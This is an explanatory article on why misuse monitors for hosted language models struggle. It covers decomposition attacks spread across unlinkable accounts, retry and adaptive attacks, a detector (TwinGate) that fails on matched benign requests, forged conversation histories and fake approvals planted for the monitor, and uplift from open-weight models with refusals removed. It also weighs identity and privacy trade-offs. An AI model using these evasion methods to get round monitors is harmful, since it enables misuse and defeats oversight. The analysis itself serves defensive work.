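Clustering finds similar requests, but it can't show who will combine the answers. In a case from an OpenAI threat report, people applying for remote jobs under false identities used a chatbot for steps such as cover letters and interview answers, which honest applicants also ask for.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor can't always distinguish one attacker using several accounts from several unrelated users. Suppose three accounts request parts *A*, *B* and *C* of a harmful program. The accounts could belong to one attacker or to three strangers. If the service receives exactly the same messages, account details and timing in both cases, any monitor must make the same decisions in both. Extra classifiers, summaries or activations calculated from those messages can't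 distinguish the two cases either.

To test this, the researchers built 91 harmful programming tasks that attackers can split into harmless-looking functions. They collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. A monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table shows results, in per cent, for task families kept for the final test, with the attacker given one attempt at each function.

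| What the monitor could use | Attacks that succeeded | Matching harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no defence) | 100 | 0 |
| The best realistic method within both limits | 97.6 | 0.6 |
| Exact knowledge of what each request provides, added up over all users | 0 | 22.3 |
| The same knowledge, added up separately for each identity | 100 | 0 |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0 | 0 |

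A monitor can interpret a request perfectly and still have no information about where the answer goes. In these results, such a monitor had to choose between mistaking unrelated users for one attacker and missing an attacker who used several identities. Only information about who combined the answers solved the problem, and no real service has that information.

#### Retries make the problem worse

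If the attacker needs several pieces, and piece *i* gets past the monitor with probability *r*ᵢ on each attempt, the chance of obtaining all of them within *R* attempts per piece is

*V* = Π [1 − (1 − *r*ᵢ)ᴿ]

where Π means multiplying the results for all the pieces. With three pieces and a 30% chance for each, one attempt gives a 2.7% chance of success. Ten attempts give about 92%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that a failed attempt has no consequences for the next.

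The attacker can also learn from each decision, while the monitor gets no feedback on whether it blocked an attacker or an honest user. In the experiments, a standard learning program that saw only whether each attempt was "allowed" or "blocked" reached a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who kept to one approach.

Established accounts can help a monitor distinguish honest users from attackers. When honest users who needed a function came from a recognisable group and attackers used new identities, a rule against newcomers stopped every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. When honest users also had new identities, stopping every attack meant blocking 17.5% of those requests. Even in the favourable case, Sun and colleagues calculated that attackers would succeed 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

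These percentages come from a constructed test. The researchers assigned the attacker's role at random among matching requests, so wording and timing gave no clue to the attacker, whereas a careless real attacker might leave some. They also kept only tasks that could be split and had enough matching harmless requests, which left 91 of the 491 they screened. The success rates therefore don't show what share of all harmful tasks an attacker could complete this way.

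#### Why an earlier result looked much better

Bowen Sun, the lead author, had reported a far more encouraging result four months earlier in *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which described a detector that uses no account information. One network learns to place fragments of the same harmful goal close together, while another reduces false alarms from harmless requests on similar topics. The detector caught more than 76% of malicious goals with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

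In the later test, TwinGate blocked nothing at its chosen threshold, and every attack succeeded. The most likely reason is that the original harmless requests came from general instruction collections and the attacks came from collections of harmful requests, so subject matter could help to distinguish them. In the later test, both groups asked for the same functions. The deployed version also cut off part of its input, but a corrected version still had an AUROC of 0.50 in telling attack requests from matching harmless ones.

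### A history that never happened

A monitor can also receive a false record. When a business uses a model through a programming interface, its software often sends the whole conversation with every request. That software could leave out an earlier refusal or insert answers the model never gave, as in the invented dialogues of many-shot attacks. A monitor that reads only the submitted text cannot check whether the record is accurate.

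A provider can prevent this by storing the conversation itself and ignoring the customer's version. It can also sign each exchange, using a secret key to calculate a short code from the text. If anyone changes a word, the code no longer matches. The code has to cover the whole conversation so far, because otherwise a customer could remove or reorder genuine exchanges.

Storing conversations means keeping more private text, while signing them causes problems for honest developers, who shorten long conversations to save money, correct errors and transfer chats from other models. All of these changes would invalidate the signature. A provider could still accept an unsigned history but have the monitor treat all of it as text written by the user. A valid signature would prove only that the exchange took place, and the user could have lied throughout. Checking the draft answer remains useful whether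 or not the history is signed.

Attackers can aim false evidence at the monitor too. In the two-month test of the cross-account monitor, some testers inserted fake approvals and fake classifier results into the text it would read. The monitor detected this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%).

### Models that run without a provider

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it privately, with no provider reading the conversation. Brown and colleagues (2025) note that modest additional training can remove the model's refusals. Sun and colleagues used such a model, a modified Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, as the attacker in their tests. It planned the task and assembled the results, and the monitored service received only the individual requests.

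IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* (2026) describes GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as a powerful open-weight model without guardrails and says its benchmark results match those of Anthropic's Mythos. The article summarises a company podcast and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence for that comparison, but the general point does not depend on it.

Local models limit what monitoring can achieve, but they don't make it pointless. Brown and colleagues define the "uplift" from a hosted model on a set of tasks *T* as

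Δ(*T*) = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

where *r*(attack) is the share of tasks an attacker completes with the hosted model's help and *r*(weak) is the share the attacker's own model completes alone. If the figures are 50% and 5%, a perfect monitor could prevent 45 percentage points of misuse. If a new open model raises the second figure to 40%, only 10 points remain.

A hosted service can offer uplift even if the attacker has the same model at home. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home computer that produces one token per second and a provider's hardware that produces 100. That difference in speed could decide whether an attack is practical for an agent that has to try many plans.

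### What it costs to know more about users

Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and adopt measures such as access controls and user monitoring. These measures provide information that no message contains, but much of the burden falls on honest users.

Linking conversations has worked in at least one serious case. In 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, in which the attackers had split the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts. The public report does not specify how the attackers divided the work among accounts, so it is unclear from this case how well such an investigation would work against someone who changes identity for every request.

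Bans matter more if a new account is hard to get. A provider could require a verified payment method or an identity document, and rapid switching between accounts might attract attention. Suppose an attack needs seven pieces, with ten attempts at each, and the attacker uses a new identity every time. The 70 identities would cost $70 at $1 each, or $3,500 at $50 each. The higher price might deter a petty fraudster but would be unlikely to deter a government. Identity checks also exclude honest people who lack documents or have good reason to remain anonymous, such as a journalist's source.

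Verified access can also let honest users do more. A provider that has confirmed a security firm's identity could let the firm's staff ask questions that are blocked for everyone else, which would reduce false alarms for specialists. Independent researchers and students may find it harder to qualify. A verified user can also pass answers to someone else.

#### Privacy

The most helpful measures require the most intrusive records. A buffer of a user's 30 most suspicious prompts would hold an innocent person's most alarming questions, perhaps about drugs, violence or suicide. A monitor that works across accounts is more intrusive still, because it evaluates one person's request alongside text from strangers. It could refuse someone partly because of what another user wrote, and a human reviewer checking the decision would have to read both people's conversations.

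Deleting data sooner protects users but leaves the monitor with less history to check. For example, Anthropic stores Fable 5 data for 30 days, so if an attacker split an attack into seven requests and sent one every two weeks, the monitor would never have more than three of them at once. The provider could keep a risk score or a summary after deleting the text, but an innocent user would find it hard to challenge a score without the text it was based on.

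Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as another option. These could let people prove that they hold only one account without revealing their names. This would limit new identities and retries with less loss of privacy, although two people with one account each could still pool their answers.
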